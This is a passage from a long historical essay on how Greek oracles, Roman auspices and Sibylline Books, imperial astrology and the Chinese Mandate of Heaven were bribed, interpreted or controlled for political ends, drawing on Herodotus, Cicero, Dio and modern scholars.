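The bribery later came to light, though Herodotus does not explain how. The Delphians exiled Cobon and removed Periallus from her post. Cleomenes went into exile for a time and tried to raise the neighbouring Arcadians against Sparta, then died violently at home in 490, by suicide if the official account is true. But Leotychides kept the throne that the oracle's answer had won him, and commanded the Greeks when they defeated the Persians at Mycale. Demaratus, who had been wrongly deposed, went over to the Persians and returned with their invading army.

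The oracle restored the Spartan king Pleistoanax to his throne. He had invaded Attica in 446 and retreated without a battle, and the Spartans drove him out because they suspected that the Athenians had paid him to leave. He spent his exile on Mount Lycaeum in Arcadia, in a house half inside a sanctuary of Zeus, so that anyone who came to kill him would risk sacrilege. For a long time, whenever Spartan envoys consulted Delphi, the Pythia told them to "bring back the seed of the demigod, son of Zeus" or else plough with a silver ploughshare. An ancient commentator took the threat to mean a scarcity in which food would cost roughly its weight in silver. In 427 the Spartans brought Pleistoanax home with the same dances and sacrifices that they believed had been performed when their first kings were enthroned.

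Thucydides reports in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation) that the king's enemies accused him and his brother Aristocles of bribing the priestess, but does not vouch for the charge.

Powell attributes the Spartans' compliance to events after war with Athens broke out in 431. Apollo had promised them victory if they fought with all their might, and his help whether they called on him or not. Plague then devastated Athens but barely touched the Spartans' part of Greece. Since Apollo was traditionally the sender of disease, the promise seemed to be coming true. Powell suggests that the Spartans pressed the oracle to learn what else they had to do to win, and the answer they got was about Pleistoanax. He adds that if the Pythia would speak of nothing else, they were also getting no advice on their other worries. This gave the oracle power over its clients that did not depend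 on the quality of its answers.

After Pleistoanax returned, the war went badly, and in 425 the Athenians captured about 120 Spartan citizens on the island of Sphacteria. At every setback his enemies told the Spartans that they were suffering because he had obtained his recall illegally. Thucydides says this is why he wanted peace, since there would then be fewer disasters to blame on him. Any defeat would seem to confirm the accusation and no evidence could refute it, but he kept his throne.

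### Lysander's failed attempts

Lysander, the general who defeated Athens in 405, had less luck with the oracles. He came from a family descended from Heracles but not from either royal house, and he wanted Sparta to choose its kings from a wider group. Plutarch tells the story in his *Life of Lysander*, partly from the fourth-century historian Ephorus. Lysander memorised a speech that a professional writer had composed for him, but he thought it would fail unless he first frightened his fellow citizens with oracles. He tried to corrupt the Pythia and then, through an intermediary, the priestesses of Zeus at Dodona in north-western Greece, but failed both times. He then went in person to the oracle of Ammon in the Libyan desert and offered its interpreters a great deal of money. They took offence and sent messengers to Sparta to denounce him, but the Spartans acquitted him.

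Lysander's last scheme did not involve bribing the Pythia. A woman on the Black Sea coast claimed that Apollo was the father of her son, Silenus. Lysander's agents spread her story and a supposed response from Delphi that the priests held ancient secret oracles which only a child of Apollo could read. When the boy grew up, he was to go to Delphi, prove his birth to complicit priests, and read out before many witnesses a prophecy that the Spartans would do better to choose their kings from the best citizens. The plan failed because one of the accomplices lost his nerve at the critical moment.

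Nobody in Sparta found this out while Lysander was alive. After he was killed in battle in 395, King Agesilaus went through Lysander's papers on other business and found the speech. He wanted to publish it, but the chief magistrate, Lacratidas, advised him to bury it with Lysander because it was too persuasive. Agesilaus was not a neutral witness, since the speech attacked his own office, and a speech about the kingship does not prove that Lysander tried to bribe three oracles. Powell allows that Lysander's enemies may have invented the whole affair, but points out that even an invented plot shows Spartans took for granted that words from Delphi could change their constitution.

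Lysander had already used an oracle to change the succession. In about 400 he backed Agesilaus, who was lame, for the throne. An oracle expert named Diopeithes produced a prophecy warning Sparta against a "maimed royalty". Lysander replied that the god meant a kingship maimed by a bastard, which people suspected the rival candidate of being, and Agesilaus became king. Arguing about what the prophecy meant cost Lysander nothing, and there was no bribe to be discovered.

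### Why the oracle kept its clients

No one in these cases detected a corrupt answer by examining it. The charges came from people with other reasons to be angry or from confidants who talked, usually after the decision had taken effect. The exception was Ammon, where the interpreters themselves reported the offered bribe, though the accused still went free. The only officials known to have lost their positions were Cobon's priestess and, if he held any office, Cobon himself.

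Removing Periallus did not damage Apollo's reputation, and by 480 another priestess, Aristonice, was answering the Athenians about the Persian invasion. The Spartans complained that the Alcmaeonids, rather than the god, had prompted the Pythia, which implied that an honest Pythia would have given them his real opinion. Anthropologists call this *secondary elaboration*, an explanation that accounts for a failed answer while preserving trust in the method. As in Babylonia, the blame fell on a person rather than the method, and such a scandal draws attention away from whether the honest answers were any better.

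The oracle's wording also protected it. In 431 it promised the Spartans victory only if they fought with all their might, so a defeat would show that they had not. When the men on Sphacteria surrendered, the promise must have looked even more accurate.

Trust in Delphi did suffer, however. By 414 the Spartans had decided that they were to blame for starting the war in 431 and deserved their misfortunes, although Apollo had encouraged them to fight. Powell thinks the accusations about Pleistoanax had probably lowered the shrine's credibility, and that the Spartans put more faith in signs everybody could see, such as earthquakes and defeats. They also had a check on divination that Delphi lacked. When a Spartan king sacrificed on campaign, senior officers stood around him, and two of the five ephors, the magistrates who supervised the kings, watched what each person did.

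Scholars still disagree about how much any of this influenced Spartan policy. Powell quotes Joseph Fontenrose, who concluded from the responses he judged genuine that Delphi had no "direct and active influence" on the Greek states, and W. K. Pritchett, who thought its influence immense. We can't settle the matter from the surviving stories, because most of them are moral tales about notorious leaders, told by people who wanted those leaders to look bad. But the tellers expected their audience to believe that a king could lose his throne because of what the Pythia said.

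The Spartans could also take their question to a second shrine, though this was a weaker test than it sounds. In the early fourth century, one of their kings got an answer from Zeus at Olympia and then asked at Delphi whether Apollo agreed with his father, Zeus. Powell thinks the king wanted to pressure the oracle, since Apollo could hardly be seen to contradict him.

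## Ambiguous Delphic answers and the people who interpreted them

Cleomenes had to influence the Pythia herself because her answer about Demaratus settled the matter. Other Delphic answers were unclear until someone interpreted them, so a politician could use one without any contact with Delphi if his fellow citizens accepted his interpretation.

### Croesus and the great empire

Croesus ruled Lydia, in what is now western Turkey. After Cyrus of Persia overthrew the kingdom of the Medes to the east, Croesus wondered whether he could stop the Persians before they grew stronger. According to Herodotus, in the translation hosted by Boston University (2013), he first tested seven oracles, six in the Greek world and one in Libya. He sent envoys to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they left his capital, Sardis, what he was doing at that moment. That day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb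 and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid. The Pythia at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell them cooking. Croesus decided that the oracles at Delphi and the shrine of Amphiaraus were genuine.

Croesus's test of the oracles was well designed. All the envoys asked on the same day about something nobody could guess, and Croesus knew the right answer. A priestess without second sight could have passed only if someone had told her the answer, so the episode is probably a legend or the result of a leak. Even taken at face value, the test showed only that the Pythia could know a distant fact, not that she would put what she knew into words Croesus could act on.

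He then sent enormous gifts to Delphi, including a 600-pound lion of pure gold, and asked both oracles whether to make war on Persia and whether to look for allies. Both replied that if he fought the Persians he would bring down a mighty empire, and that he should ally himself with the most powerful Greeks. He was overjoyed and gave every man in Delphi an ounce of gold. When he asked whether his reign would be long, the Pythia told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. He invaded, fought Cyrus at Pteria without a clear result, went home for the winter and dismissed his mercenaries. Cyrus followed him and took Sardis after a fourteen-day siege.

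The prediction about the empire came true, but it would also have come true if Croesus had won, since Persia would then have fallen. If he had thought beforehand that a decisive war was equally likely to destroy either side, the answer would have given him no reason to change those odds, because it fit both results equally well. At most, he could have learned from it that the war would end in one side's collapse, which should have made a king with so much to lose more careful. Only a stalemate would have counted against the prediction, and the battle at Pteria nearly produced one. Even then, a believer could have kept waiting, since the Pythia had set no date.

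A Lydian named Sandanis warned Croesus that the Persians wore leather and drank water, so he would gain nothing by defeating them and would lose everything he had if they defeated him. Croesus ignored him. Herodotus mentions nobody who questioned the king's interpretation of the oracle, so the man who most wanted the war also decided what the oracle meant.

After his defeat, Croesus got permission from Cyrus to send his chains to Delphi and ask whether the god made a habit of deceiving people who had behaved well. The Pythia replied that he should have asked whose empire she meant, and that the mule was Cyrus, the son of a Median princess and a Persian of lower rank. Croesus accepted that he was to blame, but the oracle's defence is not a good one, because he had gone back to ask how long he would reign and had received another riddle.

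Arieti's stronger objection is that the advice to find allies makes sense only if the mighty empire was Persia, because Croesus could have lost the war without any help. If so, the oracle misled him, and the ambiguity served as an excuse afterwards. The classicist Peter Green took a similar view in The New York Review of Books in 1979, arguing that Delphi had encouraged Croesus, in whatever words, and that the priests then had to explain away an embarrassing mistake.

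### The wooden wall

Unlike Croesus, who interpreted the oracle alone, the Athenians did so in public. In 480 BC, with the Persian king Xerxes about to invade, they sent envoys to Delphi. Herodotus reports that the priestess Aristonice told them to flee "to the ends of the earth", because fire and war would ruin the whole city. The envoys despaired. Timon, a prominent Delphian, advised them to go back carrying the boughs of suppliants. They returned with the boughs and told the god they would stay in his temple until they died unless he gave them a better prophecy.

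Aristonice's new answer was milder. She said Zeus would grant Athena a wooden wall, which alone would survive to help the Athenians and their children, but she ended by warning that "divine Salamis", an island just off the Athenian coast, would bring death to women's sons. The envoys had refused to leave with her original answer, which clearly advised the Athenians to run away, but they wrote this one down and took it home.

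In Athens some of the older men said that the wooden wall was the Acropolis, which once had a thorn hedge around it. Others said it was the fleet. The lines about Salamis troubled those who favoured the ships, because the professional readers of oracles took them to mean that the Athenians would fight at sea near the island and lose. These experts wanted the Athenians to offer no resistance and settle in another country.

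Themistocles, a politician who had recently become prominent, disagreed. He argued that the god would have called the island "cruel" rather than "divine" if he had meant Athenian deaths, so the sons who were to die must be the enemy's. According to Herodotus, the Athenians judged him "a better counsellor than the readers of oracles". They prepared to fight at sea, and the Greeks won at Salamis.

Themistocles' argument from one adjective was thin, since poets use such epithets freely. But everyone in the assembly could follow it, and it came with a plan for staying in Attica. He also had a stake in the reading, because he had persuaded the Athenians to build up their navy a few years earlier. The assembly may have chosen the policy and accepted whatever reading went with it. Still, he evidently could not just argue for a sea battle on its merits, and had to interpret the verses in a way that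 supported using the ships.

If the Persians had won, the dead sons would have been Athenian, and people would have remembered the oracle-readers as the men who had understood. Apollo would have been right either way. The risk of being wrong had passed from the oracle to its interpreters, along with the influence. The Pythia's verses did not tell the Athenians whether to fight or emigrate, so the person whose interpretation they believed made the decision.

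The Athenians interpreted their oracle in public, so they heard rival readings before they acted, whereas Croesus heard only his own. That was an advantage, but their victory does not prove that the assembly reasoned well, because Athens could have lost the battle after the same debate.

### Collectors and sellers of oracles

The experts Themistocles defeated were *chresmologues*, travelling professionals who collected, recited and interpreted oracles. They credited their verses to Apollo or to legendary prophets such as Bacis, Musaeus and the Sibyl. One of them, Diopeithes, produced the warning to Sparta about a lame king. Themistocles could only argue about the meaning of a text the whole city had heard, but a chresmologue could also supply the text. Comic playwrights mocked the profession.

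The most notorious chresmologue was Onomacritus, an Athenian who had arranged the oracles of Musaeus. According to Herodotus, the poet Lasus caught him inserting a verse of his own, which predicted that the islands off Lemnos would vanish into the sea. Hipparchus, the brother of the tyrant Hippias, banished Onomacritus from Athens for it, though the two had been close friends.

Years later Hippias's family, by then in exile themselves, made up their quarrel with Onomacritus and took him to the Persian court at Susa. They wanted Xerxes to invade Greece. The family praised Onomacritus highly whenever he came before the king, and he recited prophecies, including one that a Persian must bridge the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe. He left out every verse that threatened the Persians with disaster.

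Onomacritus could mislead Xerxes at Susa by choosing which verses to recite, without forging any. Suppose his collection held forty verses about Persia, half of them promising and half threatening. Five verses picked at random would all be promising only about 2 per cent of the time, so a king who thought he was hearing a fair sample would conclude that the old prophets were almost unanimous. Lasus had caught a line that didn't belong in the collection, but every line recited at Susa could have been authentic. Nobody could catch Onomacritus by examining those lines, so Xerxes needed someone to read him the verses that had been left out.

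It is uncertain how much the recitals mattered. The princes of Thessaly and a Persian adviser who wanted to govern Greece were also urging the king to invade. Herodotus presents the oracles as one of several influences on him, and with so many people urging him on, he may have needed little persuading.

### Did the Pythia speak in riddles?

Joseph Fontenrose, in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), argued that most of the famous riddles never came from Delphi at all. He catalogued 535 responses, while H. W. Parke and D. E. W. Wormell had counted 615 in 1956. The totals differ mainly because the scholars disagreed about what counts as a separate response, according to Kindt, in *Revisiting Delphi*. Fontenrose sorted his by how long after the supposed consultation somebody first recorded them, and put them in four classes:

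- *Historical* responses, which a writer or an inscription recorded soon after the event
- *Quasi-Historical* responses, which belong to historical times but first appear in later writers
- *Legendary* responses, which belong to myth
- *Fictional* responses, which come from plays and other invented stories

Only 75 of the 535 responses (14 per cent) are Historical. Raphals, who has tabulated them by topic, dates none of them before 440 BC. She labels 48 as concerning cult, such as whether to found a festival or build a temple, seven as concerning war and seven as concerning government. People typically asked which god they should sacrifice to, or whether it was better to do one thing or another, and the answer often repeated the form of the question. "Not one can be considered an extraordinary utterance," Fontenrose wrote. He puts all the replies to Croesus in the Quasi-Historical class.

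The longer the gap between an event and the first record of it, the more riddles there are, as one would expect if storytellers improved the answers. In a story Kindt retells, the Pythia promised Phalanthus of Sparta that he would win a city when he saw rain fall from a clear sky. He had given up hope when his wife Aethra, whose name means "clear sky", wept on his head, and that night he captured Tarentum. No priestess could have planned this. Kindt also notes that the predictions in all but one of these stories come true, a record no real forecaster has.

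Powell describes a harder case from the Persian invasion. Delphi supposedly told the Spartans that they would either see the Persians sack their city or mourn a king whom not even the strength of lions could hold. King Leonidas, whose name contains the Greek word for lion, then died at Thermopylae. The fit is so neat that scholars suspect somebody composed the verses afterwards. The priests might have heard that Leonidas would command a dangerous campaign, but Herodotus dates the oracle to the start of the war, when probably nobody knew this. However, Powell adds that exact dates are among the first things people forget.

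Green objects that Fontenrose's method is circular. He says that in practice Fontenrose accepts a response as historical only if it is free of ambiguity and foresight, then reports that historical responses are free of them. This may be unfair, since Fontenrose's classification is based on dates. But dating is also a problem, because hardly any Greek prose survives from before 450 BC that could have recorded a response promptly. A response given in 550 could not easily have qualified as Historical, however mundane it was. Fontenrose concluded that almost all the responses from about 750 to 450 were not genuine, but the lack of early records is equally compatible with the oracle having given ambiguous answers throughout that period.

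Green also suggests why later answers were plain. After backing Croesus and then expecting a Persian victory in 480, Delphi had reason to avoid political predictions and keep to questions of ritual, where events could not prove it wrong. Fontenrose himself conceded that the wooden wall answer would have been hard to forge, because older Athenians would have remembered whether the envoys brought it home. That is a good argument that the gist of the story is true, but not that the answer contained the adjective Themistocles relied on.

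The surviving record may also be biased, because a city had good reason to carve a ruling about a festival on stone, which its priests would need to consult for generations, and much less reason to preserve advice about a single campaign. Plain answers could matter politically too. Fontenrose classes as Historical both Sparta's question about going to war with Athens in 431 and the order that restored Pleistoanax.

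Kindt thinks the argument over authenticity is largely a mistake. The Greeks themselves were often unable or unwilling to separate the real from the imaginary in these stories. She would rather ask how each author told them and what they reveal about how people succeeded or failed in making sense of the god's words. This leaves open whether any ruler ever received a riddle from Delphi, but the answer hardly mattered to a chresmologue's power. His audience had to accept that the god spoke in riddles and that the chresmologue could explain them, whoever had written the verses.

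Other scholars see ambiguity as part of how consultation worked. *On the Decline of Delphic Divination in the Fourth Century BCE* borrows the phrase "oracular dialogue" for the debate among people who must interpret an answer before they can act on it, and treats that debate as the hallmark of Greek divination. On this view, the god handed the decision back to the client, as he did with the Athenian assembly. The paper argues that writing ended this practice.

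An inscription records an elaborate procedure the Athenians used in 352/1 BC to decide whether to lease out some sacred land at Eleusis. Officials wrote the two alternatives on two pieces of tin and sealed them in a gold jar and a silver jar, so that nobody knew which jar held which. The envoys asked the Pythia only which jar to follow. Bowden, who examines a single Athenian consultation of this kind in *Believing in Oracles*, has suggested that the method may have been standard practice in the fourth century and even in the fifth. The paper on Delphi's decline doubts the earlier date, because fifth-century Athenians did not yet rely on writing in this way.

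The Pythia chose between the jars without knowing what she was choosing, so she could not favour anyone, and no chresmologue could argue about what "gold" meant. But somebody had to write the two alternatives, and the Pythia could not choose anything else an Athenian might want to do with the land.

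## Auspices, the Sibylline Books and astrologers in Roman politics

The Athenians had to send envoys to Delphi to learn which of two sealed jars Apollo had chosen. Roman magistrates consulted Jupiter at home, often on the morning of the planned action, and asked only whether he permitted it that day. They looked for his answer in signs called *auspices*, mostly from birds and the sky. A bad sign applied only to that day, and the magistrate could ask again the next, so a refusal usually meant only a delay. Cicero, who was one of the *augurs*, the priests expert in these signs, insisted that Roman augurs did not foretell the future.

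### Magistrates, augurs and chickens

The magistrate took the auspices himself, with an assistant and often a keeper of sacred chickens. Cicero describes the routine of his own day with contempt. The magistrate asks his assistant to tell him when there is "silence", meaning that nothing has spoiled the ritual, and the assistant says there is without looking round. The magistrate then asks when the chickens begin to eat, and is told they already are. A crumb falling from a beak counted as a good sign, and crumbs were bound to fall because the birds arrived caged and starving and snatched at their food. Cicero asks how a sign forced in this way can be divine.

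The augurs ruled on whether magistrates had followed the procedure for taking the auspices. A fault was called a *vitium*, which could mean either a bad sign or a human mistake, and a ruling could invalidate something already done. In 162 BC the consuls Scipio and Figulus resigned because the augurs decided that their election had broken augural law. The evidence was a letter from Tiberius Gracchus, who had presided over the election.

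Driediger-Murphy (2011), in *Human Will and Divine Will in Roman Divination*, describes how, in 168 BC, the consul Gaius Licinius Crassus fixed the date for his troops to assemble without taking the auspices properly. The augurs found a fault, so his citizen legions stayed in Rome and he went to Gaul with only the allied troops. Meanwhile, his colleague Paulus became famous by defeating the king of Macedon.

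The augurs were political insiders. Among them, Cicero had been consul, and Marcus Marcellus had been consul five times. Marcellus used to say that when he wanted to carry out a manoeuvre without interference from the auspices, he travelled in a closed litter so that he would not see them.

### Claudius Pulcher goes to sea

In 249 BC, during Rome's first war with Carthage, the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher was preparing for a sea battle when his chickens refused to eat. According to a famous story, he threw them into the sea so that they could drink instead. He lost the battle, and the Roman people condemned him. His colleague Lucius Junius, who had also sailed against the auspices, killed himself.

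The chickens' bad omen did not stop Claudius from fighting, but it made him easier to punish after he lost. That is a weaker check, because it only works if the commander loses. In 223 BC the Senate recalled the consul Gaius Flaminius over alarming portents and a flaw in the auspices at his election, but he fought anyway and won. Bad signs therefore did little to deter commanders who felt sure of victory, including the overconfident ones who most needed stopping.

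Defeats also left it unclear whether the signs meant anything. In *On Divination*, Cicero's brother Quintus points out that Flaminius ignored the auspices again in 217 BC and died with his army. Cicero replies that a year later Paulus, the father of the Paulus who won in Macedonia, obeyed them and died with his army at Cannae.

### Bibulus watches the sky

Romans passed laws and elected magistrates in assemblies, and *obnuntiatio* was the right to halt an assembly by announcing a bad omen. The historian Yann Berthelet writes that augurs, magistrates and tribunes of the plebs (officials who represented ordinary citizens) all held this right, and that the omen could be real or merely alleged.

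Lightning was the most useful omen for this purpose. Cicero says that lightning on the left was an excellent sign for everything except an assembly. He suspects that Rome's leaders made the exception so that they could decide which votes were valid. Cassius Dio reports in his *Roman History*, written in the early third century AD, that consulting the sky stopped all voting for that day, whether the sign was good or bad, so opponents of a bill could block a vote just by announcing that they would watch the sky.

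Suppose lightning appears over Rome on one morning in twenty. If the rule requires an opponent to see lightning before he can stop an assembly, an honest one can stop about ten assemblies in 200, and he cannot choose which. If he only has to watch for it, he can stop all 200. He then has a veto that nobody can check, because he makes no claim about the sky that could be false.

In 59 BC the consul Bibulus spent most of a year trying to use this veto against his colleague, Julius Caesar. He and three tribunes first delayed one of Caesar's laws until they ran out of excuses. According to Dio, Bibulus then declared every remaining day of the year sacred, so that the people could not legally meet. Caesar named a day for the vote anyway, and a crowd occupied the Forum overnight. Bibulus forced his way through to speak, but people threw him down the temple steps, broke the rods that symbolised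 his office and beat the tribunes, and the law passed.

The Senate refused to annul the law the next day, and Bibulus stayed at home for the rest of his term. *Attempts at Rescinding Caesar's Bills of 59 B. C* (1977) describes the edicts he sent out, declaring that he was watching the sky and that any legislation was therefore illegal, but Caesar carried on legislating.

The law was less clear than Caesar's success suggests. Mitchell (1986), in *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio*, finds no documented case of anyone using sky-watching in this way before 59. He thinks it likely that no earlier magistrate had held an assembly despite such an announcement, so both consuls were probably acting without precedent. Driediger-Murphy later argued that watching alone legally barred public business, because the magistrate had asked Jupiter a question and was awaiting the answer. But in 57 BC the tribune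 Milo posted a notice that he would watch the sky on every voting day, and he still had to run to the voting ground to announce a bad omen in person. If the law required this in 59 too, Bibulus's notices had no legal force. Mitchell doubts that it did, because Bibulus's contemporaries took the notices seriously.

One of those contemporaries was the tribune Clodius, an enemy of Cicero. Early in 58 BC he passed a law limiting obnuntiatio. According to Dio, he planned to prosecute Cicero and feared that someone would use omens from the sky to delay the trial. Cicero claimed that the law abolished the right entirely, but his own writings mention people using it afterwards, and scholars have proposed at least five versions of what the law said. Later that year Clodius quarrelled with Caesar and relied on the practice he had restricted. He obtained a public ruling from the augurs and argued that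 Caesar's laws were invalid because Bibulus had been watching the sky.

Bibulus's announcements of bad omens did not stop the legislation, though they left Caesar's laws open to challenge. The more often a magistrate uses an easy veto, the less people can learn from it about Jupiter's will, and Bibulus used his against everything. By the end, people already knew that he opposed Caesar and could infer nothing more from his notices.

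### The verse about the king of Egypt

Romans believed that one of their early kings, Tarquin, had acquired the *Sibylline Books*, a collection of Greek prophecies. According to the Roman essayist Gellius, an old woman offered him nine books. When he laughed at her price, she burned three and asked the same price for the other six. She then burned three more, and he paid the full price for the last three.

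Only the priests in charge of the Books, who numbered ten in the second century BC and later fifteen, could read them, and only when the Senate told them to. Nobody could announce a verse to the people without a vote of the Senate. The Senate usually ordered a consultation after a disaster or a portent, and the priests reported which rites would appease the gods. In 143 BC, after a tribe in the Alps had defeated a consul's army, they prescribed a sacrifice inside Gallic territory, and two of them travelled out to the consul. Neither citizens nor most senators could check whether a verse was really in the Books.

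At the start of 56 BC, lightning struck a statue of Jupiter near Rome. The Senate had been planning to restore Ptolemy XII, the exiled king of Egypt, who had spent heavily on bribes. Dio quotes the verse that the priests found in the Sibylline Books, which advised the Romans, if a king of Egypt came asking for help, to "refuse him not friendship, nor yet succour him with any great force". Word leaked out, and the tribune Gaius Cato, afraid that the Senate would suppress the verse, brought the priests before the people and made them recite it.

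Dio says the Senate was amazed at the coincidence. It may have been no accident, because the verse ruled out an army, and Pompey's opponents did not want him to command one. The priests may have composed the verse, or searched a large collection until they found something that fitted, as Onomacritus could do with his oracles at the Persian court. Only the priests could read the Books, so nobody else could tell which they had done.

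The verse worked for a while, and the senators cancelled their earlier decision. Some now proposed that Pompey should escort Ptolemy home with only two attendants. Others feared that even this would make Pompey too powerful, and Dio reports that they blocked it by citing his responsibility for the grain supply. Ptolemy gave up and went to live in a temple at Ephesus.

Then Pompey sent orders to Gabinius, the governor of Syria, who took a bribe and restored Ptolemy with an army. Dio writes that Gabinius's supporters defended him at his trial by saying that the Sibyl had meant a different time and a different king, and that her verses in any case laid down no punishment. He was acquitted after spending vast sums, though another court later convicted him of plundering his province. The secrecy of the Books had kept people from disputing their contents, but Cato had made this verse public, so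 Gabinius's supporters could argue about its meaning, as Themistocles had done with the wooden wall.

### Political tool or real constraint

The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, admired Roman religion because he thought it held the state together. In his view, Rome's leaders had filled public and private life with ceremony to control the common people, whom only fear of unseen powers could restrain. A state made up of wise men might not need it. But his evidence is about magistrates. A Greek official, he says, will steal a single talent of public money despite ten copyists, ten seals and twenty witnesses, while Romans in charge of far larger sums stay honest because they have sworn an oath. If Polybius was right about this, religion also restrained the leaders who were supposed to be using it to control the common people.

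Cicero argued both for and against divination. In *On Divination* he denies that it exists, yet says that Claudius and Junius deserved to die for defying the auspices. He wants to keep the augurs and their rites because they are useful to the state and because he respects popular opinion. In 56 BC, after strange events near Rome, soothsayers told the Senate that people were treating sacred places as profane. Clodius and Cicero each claimed that this referred to the other, and in his speech on the soothsayers' answers Cicero treated it as an authoritative divine warning.

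Cicero's position in the dialogue is more coherent than it sounds, because a rule that makes a powerful man wait a day can be worth keeping even if the birds reveal nothing. But such a rule needs officials who will obey it when it goes against their interests, and Cicero describes assistants who report "silence" without looking. He adds that former magistrates with extended commands, who had no right to take auspices, now led Rome's armies.

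Modern historians have often gone further and assumed that official divination usually gave Roman politicians the answers they wanted. Driediger-Murphy calls this the "alignment" model and points out a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Scholars identify what a magistrate wanted, notice that the sign agreed, and conclude that he faked it, but a man can also receive a genuine sign that he likes. The most revealing cases are those in which a man obeyed a sign he did not want, as Esarhaddon did when he went into seclusion after his first victory in Egypt.

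She finds several of these. In 216 BC, during the war against Hannibal, the dictator Marcus Junius Pera returned to Rome to retake his auspices and forbade his deputy to fight while he was away. The Carthaginians were besieging the town of Casilinum, and it fell. In Crassus's case, she argues that the Senate had no visible motive to undermine him. It had given him two legions, and the next year it extended his command and put him on the commission to settle the peace with Macedonia.

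Livy says that in 209 BC Hannibal forged a letter to lure the consul Fabius Maximus into an ambush at Metapontum. Fabius wanted to go, but the auspices were repeatedly unfavourable, and then a reader of entrails warned him of a trap. The story is doubtful. Livy liked to present Fabius as a model of piety, and in another version Fabius recognises Hannibal's handwriting.

Driediger-Murphy developed the case in a 2019 book. Its reviewer in BMCR (*Roman Republican Augury*, 2020) objects that historians gave up the purely cynical picture long ago, and that she asserts some key points about sky-watching without proving them. She concedes that her method leaves room for politics. A sign that was unwelcome to the man who had to obey it could be very welcome to the colleague who announced it, as Bibulus's announcements about the sky were to him.

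Crassus gave way to a religious objection in 168 BC, and so did the two consuls in 162. Caesar did not in 59, nor did Gabinius a few years later. As late as 43 BC, though, the Senate put off a meeting until the next day because the magistrate who called it had been careless with his auspices. Romans seem to have kept obeying when they had little to lose and stopped when an army or a year's legislation was at stake. Some of the contrast between the earlier and later cases may come from the sources, because Cicero wrote about colleagues whose motives he knew, while Livy described men who had died long before he was born.

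### Why emperors banned forecasts

Politicians also consulted diviners outside the official system. In 87 BC the consul Octavius stayed in Rome during a civil war because astrologers and interpreters of the Sibylline Books assured him that all would be well. His enemies killed him, and an astrological chart was found on his body. In 63 BC the conspirator Lentulus claimed that Sibylline oracles had named him as the third Cornelius fated to rule Rome, after Cinna and Sulla. No magistrate or priestly college controlled prophecies like these, which could make a man ambitious.

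Augustus, the first emperor, set out to control prophecy. Suetonius says he burned prophetic books that were in circulation and kept the Sibylline ones. In AD 11, when he was in his seventies, he forbade diviners to see a client alone or to prophesy about anyone's death, even in company. Yet according to Dio, he also published the position of the stars at his own birth. SHWEP, a podcast on the history of esoteric thought, notes that an astrologer could have calculated the date of his death from this chart. Augustus was advertising his destiny while making it a crime to predict his death.

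Augustus's successor Tiberius was an expert astrologer himself. While living on Rhodes before he came to power, he kept an astrologer named Thrasyllus with him. According to Dio, both men knew what fate held for Tiberius and for Gaius and Lucius, the grandsons whom Augustus had chosen as his heirs. Tiberius once decided to push Thrasyllus off the city walls because Thrasyllus knew all his thoughts. He noticed that Thrasyllus looked gloomy and asked why. Thrasyllus said he sensed that some danger was near, and Tiberius let him live. If Tiberius took this as proof of skill, it was poor proof, because Thrasyllus had reason to feel uneasy on a wall beside a dangerous patron without any help from astrology.

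After Tiberius became emperor, people could be prosecuted for asking diviners about the imperial family. In AD 20 prosecutors accused the noblewoman Lepida of consulting astrologers about the family, as well as of adultery and poisoning. Janssen (2020), in *Religio illicita?*, concludes that in trials like hers, what people had asked generally mattered more than the method of divination.

An emperor who believed in astrology had reason to keep it from others. If the stars showed when he would die, a rival who could read his chart would know how long to wait. But the ban made sense even if the charts were worthless, because a false forecast could also lead his supporters to desert him. Suppose each of ten provincial governors would desert the emperor if he expected the other nine to do the same. They may all stay loyal for years because none of them knows what the others are thinking. But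 if they have all heard that the emperor will die in March, each can guess that the others are preparing for it and must start preparing himself.

A forecast could also embolden a man to seize power. Otho's astrologer had told him he would outlive Nero and become emperor. After Nero died, the astrologer cited the first half of the prediction as evidence for the second, and in AD 69 Otho took the throne from Galba. The historian Tacitus wrote that astrologers "will always be forbidden in our state, yet will always be retained".

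Someone who asked when an emperor would die was probably planning for what came next. Esarhaddon required his subjects to report prophecies that another man would take his throne, and Chinese emperors banned private astronomy. Roman prosecutors used clients' questions as evidence against them, which made it easy to set someone up. Harland, in *Babylonian and Persian wisdom*, translates Tacitus's account of Libo Drusus, a foolish young nobleman. His friend Firmius Catus urged him to consult astrologers, magicians and dream interpreters while collecting evidence against him, and Libo killed himself during his trial. In AD 66 an exile stole the horoscopes of two rich men from an astrologer's papers and told Nero that they wanted to seize power. One of them, Anteius, killed himself.

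After Libo's death the Senate ordered astrologers out of Italy. Dio writes that Tiberius executed the foreign ones and banished citizens who would not stop practising, but Thrasyllus kept his place. The Senate ordered another expulsion in AD 52, which Tacitus calls drastic and impotent, and the classicist Pauline Ripat doubts that mass expulsions had much effect. In AD 69 the emperor Vitellius told astrologers to leave by 1 October, and somebody put up a notice in their name ordering him to be dead by the same date. Vitellius was keen on prophecy himself. A woman of the Chatti, a German people, had promised him a long and secure reign if he outlived his mother, and when his mother died people suspected him of starving her.

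## Astronomers, portents and the Mandate of Heaven in imperial China

Chinese emperors had a government department watch the sky and often forbade private individuals to do so. Roman emperors also expelled astrologers from Italy while keeping their own, but Chinese emperors had more at stake because they claimed to rule with the approval of Heaven, which Heaven could withdraw.

The doctrine of the *Mandate of Heaven* goes back to about 1046 BC, when the Zhou overthrew the Shang kings. The Zhou said that Heaven (*tian*), the highest power in their religion, had given the Shang a mandate to govern and had taken it back because the last Shang king was a tyrant. This justified their conquest, but it also meant that their own descendants could lose the mandate for the same reason. A ruler might learn that he had lost it only when rebels took his capital.

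Scholars of the Han dynasty (206 BC–AD 220) developed a theory of how a ruler could learn early that Heaven disapproved of him. It is linked above all with Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian who advised Emperor Wu in the second century BC. He taught that Heaven first sends disasters, such as floods, to reprimand a bad ruler. If the ruler does not examine himself, Heaven sends eclipses, comets and other strange events to frighten him, and ruin follows only if he ignores those too. The dynasty's treatise on astronomy (*天文志*, online at the Chinese Text Project) compares misrule and the anomaly it causes to an object and its shadow, or a sound and its echo. It adds that a wise ruler who sees the anomaly corrects his conduct, and the danger passes.

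The Assyrians had also believed that a king could escape the danger signalled by an eclipse, but Esarhaddon did so by having a substitute die for him. Under Han theory, the emperor had to govern better, so somebody had to tell him what he was doing wrong.
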